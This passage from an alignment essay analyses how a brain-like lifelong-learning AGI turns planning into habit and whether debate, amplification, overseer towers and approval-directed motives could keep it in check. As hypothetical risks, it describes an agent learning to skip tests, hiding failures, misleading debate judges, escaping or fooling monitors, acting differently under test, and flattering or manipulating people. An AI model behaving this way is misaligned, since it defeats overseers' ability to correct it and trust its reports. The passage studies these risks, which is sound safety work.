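3. It picks a situation it remembers, uses the world model to predict what some action there would lead to, and moves that action's stored value towards the prediction.
4. It repeats the third step as often as its designers allow, then acts again.

In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting*, Sutton calls this use of learning "compiling planning results". The agent does no planning when it acts, because its stored values already contain the results of planning.

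Suppose a debugging agent gets reward for finishing quickly, and its planning values skipping a slow test at 0.8. Its stored value for skipping is only 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.25, each replay closes a quarter of the gap:

- First replay: 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.35
- Second replay: 0.35 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35) ≈ 0.46
- Third replay: 0.46 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.46) ≈ 0.55

If the stored value of running the test is 0.5, the third replay makes skipping the test a habit, even though the agent has never skipped one.

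If the company began to penalise skipping, a few more replays would undo the habit, but the agent would need spare time for them. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Dyna with enough replay has the same effect as planning, even after rewards change. With too little replay, or in a truly new situation, Dyna does no better than learning from direct experience alone.

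Replay also spreads the world model's mistakes. Suppose skipping is really worth 0.3, and the agent skips one test for every three replays. If its world model never corrected the estimate of 0.8, the stored value would keep climbing back to about 0.72. A good world model should correct itself, but only for consequences that the agent notices, so it may not correct for a bug that a customer finds six months later.

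Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes recordings of the brain's magnetic field in which a signal of backward replay appeared 160 milliseconds after a reward. The signal was associated with learning the value of an action on a path that the person had not taken. In other experiments, changes in the value of later states affected people's preferences even when a perfect planner would have ignored those states. This effect disappeared when people had to do a demanding second task at the same time.

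Neuroscientists haven't settled what replay is for when it happens away from a task. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* sets out two possibilities. The brain might use replay to improve its world model, so that the person plans better later, or to work out in advance what to do in each situation and store the result. Only the second resembles distillation. It would let the person act faster but less flexibly.

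Even then, the teacher and the student would be hard to separate. When a Dyna agent replays an action, it usually adds the stored value of the next situation to the reward, so the student's own estimates become part of its training target. The two overlap even more in Byrnes's account, because the value function evaluates the thoughts that make up planning, so a change in the agent's habits would also change how it plans.

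### Memories that the brain replays

The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, it then replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly from many experiences and can pick up general patterns without overwriting earlier learning. Asterisk notes that DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system was partly a digital version of this replay.

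*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* simulates the process with a teacher, a notebook and a student. The teacher generates examples, the notebook stores a small batch of them, and the student learns as the notebook replays the batch. The notebook recalls its examples accurately from the start but handles new ones poorly. The student gradually learns to reproduce the examples too. If the teacher is unpredictable, though, too much replay of the same few examples makes the student learn their noise as well as their pattern, so replay has to stop at the right time.

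The teacher in this simulation represents the environment, despite its name. Distillation trains a model on the considered judgement of H and the copies, whereas replay trains the agent on whatever happened to it, including its mistakes.

The brain doesn't consolidate all memories equally. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* proposes a model in which memories enter long-term storage when experience repeatedly reinforces them. This would help an overseer teach a lesson that comes up every day, but a correction given once might not last. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, proposed that surprise triggers replay. They scanned people's brains during a task that required them to combine new information about changed rewards with what they already knew. If this proposal is right,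 an agent would replay whatever departed most from its expectations. It would have no reason to revisit a shortcut that reliably worked and that nobody noticed, because the shortcut would cause no surprise.

Replay gives overseers a delay that habit formation lacks, because an experience stays in the hippocampus for some time before it becomes lasting knowledge in the neocortex. Engineers could build an AGI with a fast store for the day's memories and a slow network that learns from them at night. Before the network learns from the memories, they could examine the store, delete memories, or change how often each one is replayed.

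But the agent would already be using those memories during the day, so they would have begun to affect its behaviour by the time of the inspection, even if they weren't yet permanent. They would also be stored in the agent's own unlabelled concepts. A developer could easily remove everything from Tuesday afternoon, but would have much more trouble finding every memory that made the agent slightly more inclined to skip tests.

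### Practised steps that merge

Knowledge compilation is the psychologist John Anderson's name for what happens when someone practises a sequence of steps. A beginner recalls the instructions and follows them one at a time. With practice, steps that always occur together merge into one, and the person no longer has to recall the instructions. For example, someone can end up typing a password from habit without being able to say it.

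Suppose a task takes eight thoughts, and each round of practice merges neighbouring pairs, leaving four thoughts, then two, then one. At three thoughts a second, the task would go from nearly three seconds to a third of a second. This merging is the closest match to amplification, where each new model does in one step what the previous round did in several.

Once steps have merged into a routine, people can keep using it even when a shorter method would work. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure exact amounts of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Most repeated the long routine, which still works, instead of filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off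 3. People who hadn't practised the routine usually found the short method.

The steps merged into the long routine while people were using them, so there was no obvious moment for an overseer to intervene. Nobody set the routine as a target, and no separate student learned it. With a brain-like AGI, developers could restore a snapshot from before the practice and have the agent practise differently, but they would first have to notice that a bad routine had formed.

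### Notes that the agent studies

An agent can also write down what it has worked out and study the text later. People do this collectively with textbooks, which let a student learn in a term what took researchers decades to discover. Language-model agents already keep notes, but they normally consult them each time they need the information, whereas studying changes what the reader knows without the notes.

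Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) make the best comparison of consulting and studying in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They tested several ways of giving a language model information from Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters in 2025.

| How the model got the facts | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the right article each time | 91% | 100% |
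| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed international aid in 2025, though no single article was about that. Self-distillation, a method in which the model teaches a copy of itself, did almost as well as looking things up. Training on the plain text hardly worked. The model didn't write the articles, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an agent learns well from its own notes. A brain-like AGI might well learn more from simply reading something than this model did.

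Notes come closest to giving overseers the control that distillation gives them, because they are a written learning target that people can read. Developers can check the notes before the AGI studies them, rewrite a bad page, and have several fresh copies of an old snapshot study different editions.

However, the controls cover only the notes, which won't include any skill the agent can't put into words. The agent also remembers the work behind the notes and keeps learning from it, whatever the developers do to the text. To pass on only the approved notes, developers would have to discard that agent and continue with a copy that has read them, which would lose everything else the agent had learned.

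### Who controls the compression

The table compares the processes, assuming that the developers can save and restore snapshots.

| Process | Defined target | Separate student | Moment for inspection | Repetition at will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning becomes habit | The agent's own estimate | No | None | Yes, from a snapshot |
| Replay of memories | Whatever the agent experienced | Partly | Yes, if engineers add a pause | Yes, while the memories last |
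| Practised steps merge | None | No | None | Only by repeating the practice |
| A copy studies notes | The text | Yes | Before the copy studies | Yes |

Habits, merged steps, replay and notes all turn slow thought into fast thought, but the overseer mostly has little control over which thoughts become fast, and when. The overseer has much less control over habits and merged steps than over notes, and replay falls somewhere in between.

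In iterated amplification, H's questions and judgement decide what the next model learns to do quickly. In a lifelong learner, the agent's own rewards and attention largely determine this. The agent thinks more often about things it values, and it gets quicker at whatever it thinks about often. If it values finishing early, it will get good at finding reasons to finish early, even though nobody chose to teach it that.

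The safety argument for amplification requires that someone can check whether each new model is still trustworthy before it replaces the last one. A lifelong learner might run a test on Monday and skip it on Friday while remaining the same agent, so nobody would have had a chance to choose between the two versions. The developers could compare snapshots from the two days, but the later version would already have been working.

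Compression also removes evidence. On Monday, a monitor that reads the agent's thoughts might detect it weighing whether to skip a test. By Friday, the agent may skip the test without deliberating, leaving no reasoning for the monitor to flag. Distillation has the same drawback, but developers still have the old model for comparison.

Some animals have limited innate control of this kind. As Asterisk describes, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song, which gives it a defined target, and practises thousands of times while dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes. When it sings to a mate, the same innate circuits suppress the error signals, and the song stays as it is.

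Programmers would write the code that controls when a brain-like AGI's habits can change, so they could limit changes to supervised practice. But an agent that couldn't improve while it worked would lose much of what makes a lifelong learner worth building. The bird doesn't have this problem because the song it copies is fixed, so it can stop learning once it has the song right.

### A different kind of update

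In 2021 Byrnes considered adding to the agent's ordinary learning a second kind of update, one that brains don't have, which would make the agent imitate a particular person. If the person answers X, the developers calculate how every weight in the world model, value function and planner contributed to the agent's own answer over the last few seconds. They then adjust all the weights together to make X more likely next time.

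Developers could instead reward the agent for giving exactly the same answer as the person. Byrnes suspected that the direct update would work better, because the value function would get more information from the person's answers. A reward is a single number, while a page of text can show the agent many places where it went wrong.

This update would have a defined target, which habit formation lacks. The developers could apply the update to a copy, test the copy, and discard it if the results were bad. They could also use the answers of H and a team of copies as the target, and the update would then be a form of distillation. Byrnes didn't want to use it that way because he was sceptical of amplification. If developers had a good imitation of a trustworthy person, he preferred to let it keep running and learning, as though the person had more time to read and think.

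Byrnes had doubts about the imitation itself. To be safe in unfamiliar situations, the agent would have to reach the person's conclusions for the person's reasons. Otherwise, it would stop imitating as soon as it met a question unlike those in training, and answering such questions is much of the point of building an AGI. Byrnes thought the agent would need something like human social instincts built in before the updates began. He wasn't sure imitation would add much once engineers had built those instincts, though it might help adjust details that they couldn't work out from neuroscience.

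A correction may also fix the agent's answer without fixing the cause of the mistake. Suppose the agent recommends a transport system without mentioning maintenance, and the person's answer includes it. The agent may not have known that trains need maintenance, may not have cared, or may never have thought of it. The correction changes whichever weights most easily produce the right words, so it could teach the agent to add a sentence about maintenance without making it any more concerned about trains breaking down.

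Ordinary learning would also continue between corrections. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for short reports, and each of its twenty daily reports reduces its chance of mentioning maintenance by 2%. By evening the chance is about two-thirds of its morning value. If a nightly update closes a fifth of the gap between this chance and certainty, the chance will eventually cycle between about 43% after each update and 29% by the following evening. More frequent updates would help, but removing the reward for short reports would help more.

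### A model that teaches itself

Nobody has tried Byrnes's update on a brain-like AGI, but machine-learning researchers have tested a related idea on language models. In the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, one model plays two parts. The teacher sees a question along with an expert's worked answer. The student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each next word towards the teacher's. In theory, training minimises

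D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

where x is the question, c is the worked answer, π gives the model's probabilities, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose only two responses are possible, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.4, D is about 0.75. If the student improves to 0.8, D falls to about 0.04.

This is close to one round of amplification and distillation, because the model does better with help and then learns to do as well without it. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when it could see the relevant worked answer. The expert takes H's place but supplies the whole answer, so the method by itself can't take the model beyond what experts can demonstrate.

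The main attraction of self-distillation for a lifelong learner is that new training damages old abilities less. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's words exactly, and often makes it worse at other things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. Each skill declined under ordinary fine-tuning once the model started on the next, but the model kept all three with self-distillation. The researchers believe this is because the student learns from responses it would naturally write, and because the teacher stays fairly close to the original model.

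*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that treats solutions as paths through a graph. It proves that a model trained by self-distillation can learn new tasks while keeping its ability to solve the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites old paths that conflict with new ones and keeps the rest.

Experiments have not always agreed with the theorem. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order, using a self-distillation method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. The model's mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but had fallen to 34% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 49% before any training to 10% at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole answer instead of correcting each word, taught mathematics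 more slowly but left the model above its starting level in every category.

In the worst case, the teacher was a running average that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step. The model collapsed after the third subject and scored close to zero afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a loop in which the student picks up a quirk from the teacher, the teacher absorbs it from the student, and the quirk gets stronger with each cycle. A brain-like AGI whose habits influence its planning could form a similar loop.

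Training worked better with a teacher that stays fixed for ten steps, then copies the student's weights and stays fixed again. In mathematics training, the average score on five tests reached 72.9% with this method, compared with 71.9% with a teacher that never changed. Moving the teacher only 40% of the way toward the student at each refresh gave 71.8%, while a continuously moving teacher with a similar overall rate of change gave 65.3%. The tests covered only one subject, so they don't show that a pause prevents forgetting across several. But they suggest that a pause between rounds, which overseers want for inspection, may also make training more stable.

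### New facts and old faults

A model trained by self-distillation can also keep its old knowledge because it learns nothing new. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tried the method of Shenfeld and colleagues on news that appeared after their models were trained. The table shows the percentage of questions about new facts that models answered correctly in the two studies.

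| Study and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 89 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | 37 | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 36 | 8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 6 |

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by saying that a student who knows nothing about a subject writes mostly wrong answers, and that a teacher's word-by-word corrections to a wrong answer don't help much. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues' model also started out knowing none of the facts it was taught. The studies also differed in their questions, models and training schedules. Model size probably matters. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter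 model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

When Zhu and colleagues had the teacher comment on the expert's answer instead of the student's attempt, the models learned about as much as they did from ordinary fine-tuning and usually kept slightly more of their old abilities.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs for *Disentangling Self-Distillation* to find out why such studies disagree. On most tasks, models learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning, but it weakened their older abilities. Self-distillation usually gave a better balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities. Updating the teacher to follow the student helped up to a certain rate and hurt beyond it, and the best rate depended on the task and the model. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a moving teacher because they chose different rates.

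Two of their tasks conflicted with what the models already did. In one, the models had to do arithmetic in base nine, where 153 − 140 is 13, which equals twelve in base ten. Here, models learned much more when trained on responses the teacher wrote while looking at the worked answer than when trained on corrections to their own attempts, and they forgot only slightly more.

Results on base-nine arithmetic are a better guide to repairing an agent than results on tasks that refine what a model can already do. If developers find that an agent habitually skips tests, they need to change that habit, and a method that keeps the agent close to its present behaviour will tend to preserve it. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that their method worked poorly when a model had to change its basic way of responding. The method could even add faults, since student models sometimes began answers with "Based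 on the text" when they had been given no text.

Developers can leave known faults out of what the teacher passes on. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), a frozen copy of the previous model teaches the next one everything except the categories developers have deleted, which stay out of every later round. This works when a fault has a label, such as one category in a classifier, but a habit of cutting corners is unlabeled and may affect thousands of otherwise good answers.

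### Building in a successor

These pieces could fit together in a daily cycle. The agent works and learns during the day. In the evening, the developers make two copies of the previous night's approved version. They give one copy, the teacher, worked answers approved by people or by people assisted by other copies. The second copy, the student, learns from the teacher, and the developers test it. If the student passes, it replaces the agent the next morning; otherwise, they train another.

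This would restore all four properties that distillation gives developers, but it would discard everything the agent learned during the day except what made it into the worked answers. For a job such as maintaining software, the discarded learning might be most of what mattered. The developers could instead start from the agent as it was that evening, but the student would then inherit both the day's skills and any bad habits that the worked answers didn't address.

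Tests would catch some of these habits. If a student makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, the developers can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than one in 3,300 similar questions. Such a test would reveal frequent carelessness but could easily miss rare, deliberate misbehaviour, especially if the student can tell when it is being tested.

The cycle would also have to stay stable over far more stages than anyone has tried. The experiments that taught a model several subjects in turn had three or four stages, and the ones with four already produced serious forgetting. An agent replaced by a successor every night would go through 365 stages in its first year.

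## Can debate and amplification help if they do not train the agent?

Developers could use debate and amplification only to help the people in charge of the agent, not to train it. The agent would keep learning from its work and from the reward function its designers chose. A judge's mistake would then lead to a bad decision, but no reward would directly reinforce the argument that misled the judge.

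### Hearing both sides before a decision

Suppose the agent proposes releasing a software update. The developers start two copies of the agent from last week's snapshot and ask one to argue for the release and the other against it. Several people read the exchange, check what they can and decide. The developers then delete both copies and tell the agent only whether it may go ahead.

Most debate experiments are better evidence about this use than about training, because their debaters had not been trained on verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less sure beforehand gained more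 from a debate, so it may be best to hold debates before people take a firm position.

The debaters in that study didn't know what each judge already believed. A brain-like AGI that had worked with the same people for months would know their beliefs quite well and could tailor its arguments to them. Developers could bring in judges it had never met and have them vote before discussing the debate. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges discussed a debate, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a mistaken minority adopted the right one, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

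The agent still cares about the decision even when the verdict is kept out of its reward function. Suppose, as before, that a release earns it 20. If honest arguments get a release approved 70% of the time and misleading ones 75%, the agent can expect 14 from arguing honestly and 15 from misleading people. Both copies of the agent would want the release, including the one assigned to argue against it. Debate training would at least reward that copy for finding a flaw, but without that reward it would prefer to lose the debate.

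Developers could use another system as the critic, such as a language model with fixed weights or a second AGI whose rewards don't depend on the release. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues suggests that the critic must recognise bad proposals better than the judges do. Developers could test whether it does on past releases. Without such a critic, they need an agent that will argue well against what it wants.

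People could also hear good advice and ignore it. Byrnes's favourite plan is for a truth-seeking AGI to study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people their options, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says the plan could plausibly fail in this way. A record of accurate forecasts might help people believe the AGI. Great powers of persuasion might also help, but they would work just as well for an AGI that was wrong.

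Advice is slow, too. If three people read each debate and spend 20 minutes on it, a team of ten can decide about 80 questions in a working day, far fewer than the agent considers. The developers could use debates for releases and large purchases, but they would need another way to supervise everything else.

### Weaker AIs watching a stronger one

Weaker AI systems could help people supervise more of the agent's work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this kind of help on judgments that a court can issue when one side never responds. Reviewers have to check that each judgment meets a list of requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but with its help they did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. However, a brain-like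 AGI, unlike a court file, can change while someone is checking it.

In 2021 Byrnes considered a tower of AGIs "steering" each other. Each AGI would examine the thoughts of the one above it and send it rewards. The one above would be only slightly more capable, to keep the supervision from being too hard. Several weaker AGIs could also supervise a stronger one together, making the tower a pyramid. Because the rewards would depend on the agent's thoughts, its supervisors could in principle punish a lie that a debate judge would miss. Byrnes saw three problems with this proposal.

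1. He didn't know how one AGI would monitor another. The world model might contain millions of entries such as "if entry 98739 happens, entry 24567982 tends to follow". Byrnes was unhappy with the answer that the AGIs would figure it out.
2. Something has to supervise the lowest AGI. If people reward it for behaviour they approve of, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. If it faithfully imitates a trustworthy person instead, Byrnes thinks there are better uses for it than a tower.
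3. People's intentions might get distorted on the way up, as a message does in a game of telephone.

He concluded that the idea wasn't worth pursuing for the kind of AGI he had in mind.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how often a tower would work. Its researchers gave language models Elo ratings in two roles, as an overseer and as an AI trying to get past one. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

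1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers had models play four games, then used the resulting ratings to estimate how likely a tower of overseers was to succeed against an AI rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
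| Backdoor code | Notice a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Each figure assumes the best number of steps for that game, and the chances fall further as the AI gets stronger. A judge could win half the debates by guessing, so none of the four results is reassuring. Debate is encouraging in one way, because on three of the four sets of questions, more capable models made better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In the backdoor game, though, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

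A tower succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether extra steps help depends on who has the advantage when the overseer and the opponent are equally capable. The table applies the researchers' formula to an AI 800 points above the first overseer, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as overseer or opponent.

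| Steps in the tower | Overseer is 800 points ahead of an equally capable opponent | Equally capable players are evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 85% | Under 0.01% |

A tower can therefore extend oversight where the overseer already has the advantage, but it makes the overseer's odds worse where the two sides are evenly matched. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In Byrnes's game of telephone they aren't, because a misunderstanding at one level affects what the next level learns. The models in these experiments are now old, and they tried to deceive only because they were prompted to.

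Adding more overseers at each level may not help much. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges, with both voting and discussion, and no arrangement significantly improved the panel's accuracy.

A brain-like AGI would also need repeated oversight because it keeps learning. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after log(½)/log(1 − p) rounds. At a 1% failure rate, that takes 69 rounds, or about 16 months if rounds are weekly.

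The overseers must also want to report what they find, and a brain-like overseer could change from week to week. Developers could avoid this by using language models with fixed weights for the lower levels. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes many cases in which feedback from small, specialised checkers improved a strong language model in some respect. These checkers suit narrow jobs, such as finding errors in a calculation. They don't solve Byrnes's first problem, because nobody knows how to build one that can read an AGI's unlabelled thoughts.

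### More time instead of more copies

Suppose developers had an AGI that faithfully imitated a trustworthy person. In amplification, they would run many copies and give each a small question. Byrnes would rather let one copy keep thinking, reading and brainstorming, as the person might if they had more time. A brain-like AGI learns as it goes, so this needs no special training scheme. Byrnes was also reasonably confident that engineers could make the imitation somewhat more intelligent, for instance by enlarging its working memory, without corrupting its knowledge or motives.

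He prefers this plan because he thinks hard design work requires one mind to hold a great deal of related knowledge. Under Ought's rules, 625 workers with 15 minutes each have 156 hours in total. An AGI thinking 100 times as fast as a person would do the same amount of thinking in about an hour and a half, and at the end it could still use what it learned at the start.

In exchange, developers have to trust the imitation almost completely, including its reasons for each answer. The person it imitates must also be someone who would stay trustworthy in its position, with enormous ability and hardly anyone to talk to at its own speed.

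Even a perfect imitation of a person could drift. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano writes that thinking for a very long time might change someone's priorities. They might care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He was more comfortable relying on what a person would say after a few hours at their desk. The pessimist in Byrnes's 2026 notes adds that people start to behave in strange or harmful ways when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others. After one month, an imitation that ran day and night at 100 times human speed would have about eight more years of experience than the person.

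The plan requires some change, since a thinker who never changed their mind would have wasted the time. The developers need to distinguish changes the person would endorse from those the person would reject. The person could help by talking to the imitation every day, but at that speed 100 days would pass for the imitation between conversations. Short sessions that each start from the original snapshot would limit the drift, but the agent would lose much of the unwritten understanding that made Byrnes prefer a single thinker.

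A reader of Byrnes's notes suggested an AI that predicts where a proposed change to itself would eventually lead, and refuses the change if it would lead to something like torture. It is hard to stop such an AI from also refusing harmless changes just because they would erase some arbitrary concept it started with.

### Choosing the action an overseer would approve of

Debate as advice needs debaters who argue honestly, and a tower needs overseers that report honestly. Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as a way to give an AI motives of this kind. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

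Suppose Arthur is considering hiding a failed test from Hugh. An agent that wanted Hugh to be happy next week might hide it, since Hugh would never know. Arthur instead considers what Hugh would think of the plan, and Hugh would hate it. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is another name for iterated amplification), Byrnes credits the alignment researcher Abram Demski with a clear account of why this matters. An agent that maximises a person's future rating has a reason to brainwash them, but an agent that consults the person as they are now doesn't, because hardly anyone would approve of a plan to brainwash them.

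Hugh does have to rate actions sensibly. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to a detour and 0 to a collapse, Arthur takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

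Christiano expects mistakes in this scheme to be fairly harmless. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do its work carelessly, and Hugh would probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem.

The main drawback is that Arthur acts only on plans that look good to both it and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano therefore wanted something like amplification. Hugh's rating could be the one he would give if he had many assistants, powerful computers and a long time to think. Arthur could advise Hugh on the ratings and later oversee a more capable successor, so that overseer and agent improved together.

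Demski saw two difficulties. First, a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so Hugh can't inspect an AGI's plans himself. Arthur needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may be wrong about what Hugh would say. Second, if Arthur is inventing new technology, Hugh and an imitation of him might not understand the plan well enough to rate it. Christiano's answers depended on amplification, which Byrnes doesn't believe would work well.

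### Pride as a working example

Byrnes nevertheless wants to keep the motive, and his March 2026 essay argues that some people already have it. For example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he greatly admires Hugh, who cares about honesty, and a few words of praise from Hugh would delight him. But if Alex thinks of tricking Hugh into believing he is honest, he immediately imagines Hugh being appalled, even though the real Hugh would later be impressed. The plan therefore seems bad to Alex, and he will probably drop it. The imagined Hugh judges plans as fast as Alex can think of them, and Alex came to imagine him this way without anyone splitting a question into parts or training a successor.

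Byrnes traces this to Approval Reward, a proposed part of the brain's innate reward function that makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. Imagined approval also comes to feel good, which people experience as pride. He distinguishes Approval Reward from Sympathy Reward, which makes people feel good when a friend is happy. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might drug everyone into permanent bliss. Adding Approval Reward could restrain it by making it also care about people's preferences and about what kind of agent it was.

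In his later notes, Byrnes sketches how engineers might build Approval Reward into an AGI.

1. The AGI needs concepts for human feelings, with labels that the hand-written steering code can read. Developers might find these concepts in the world model after the AGI has watched a great deal of video.
2. It has to use those concepts when it deals with people, so the reward function should make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding.
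3. It talks with real people, who respond to what it does. The steering code sends reward when the AGI senses that a person thinks well of it. A program that recognises faces or voices could decide whose opinion counts.

He doesn't claim that this is a complete plan, and the example of Alex doesn't show how engineers could choose an AGI's standards or make them last.

### What readers objected to

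One reader of the essay suspected that people face the problem of Hugh's limited understanding too. The reader asked whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao chose mathematics because others can check the results, while philosophy and long-term strategy are much harder to judge. If so, the example of people doesn't prove that anyone can escape the problem. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but that such people also just love mathematics. He added that pride doesn't require a competent supervisor. A physicist working on string theory might try to live as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, though neither could assess the physics. Pride of this kind avoids Demski's second difficulty, but the physicist's hero can't help decide whether a technical plan is safe.

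The same reader worried that nothing would correct imagined approval once it drifted. Byrnes answered that he had no alignment plan and was studying what minds can do. The reader also suspected that people behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, and that someone could copy a safe AGI and remove its limits. Another commenter thought that having a body and growing up among others of similar ability might matter more than limited intelligence.

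That commenter also warned that people want approval from their whole group. If thousands of AIs worked together, they might come to want each other's approval more than people's, and their values could drift as a group. Developers could restrict the reward to human faces and voices, as in Byrnes's sketch, but an AGI might still learn to value the opinions of AI colleagues that helped it win human praise.

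Sycophancy is a more immediate danger. Byrnes's pessimist argues that an agent will flatter people if it wants their approval now and brainwash them if it wants their approval eventually. Even pride in being helpful could lead to flattery, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement.

Byrnes's response depends on where pride comes from. Bob might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it. Byrnes suspects that the first kind of pride would teach an AGI to seek praise however it could, since both honest and dishonest success earn praise. He would rather give it an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that these grow into pride in being right and explaining things clearly, a scheme his pessimist calls terrifyingly convoluted.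 Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way.

It is also possible that the desire for approval restrains people only when they deal with rough equals. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could find lies it could not imagine being caught in, so nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads getting caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about what others think of him.

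The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee still had to deal with people of similar intelligence. A reader of the notes pointed out that being confident that you're right may include some expectation that your peers will eventually agree. An AGI far ahead of everyone would have no such peers, and no human has ever been in that position.
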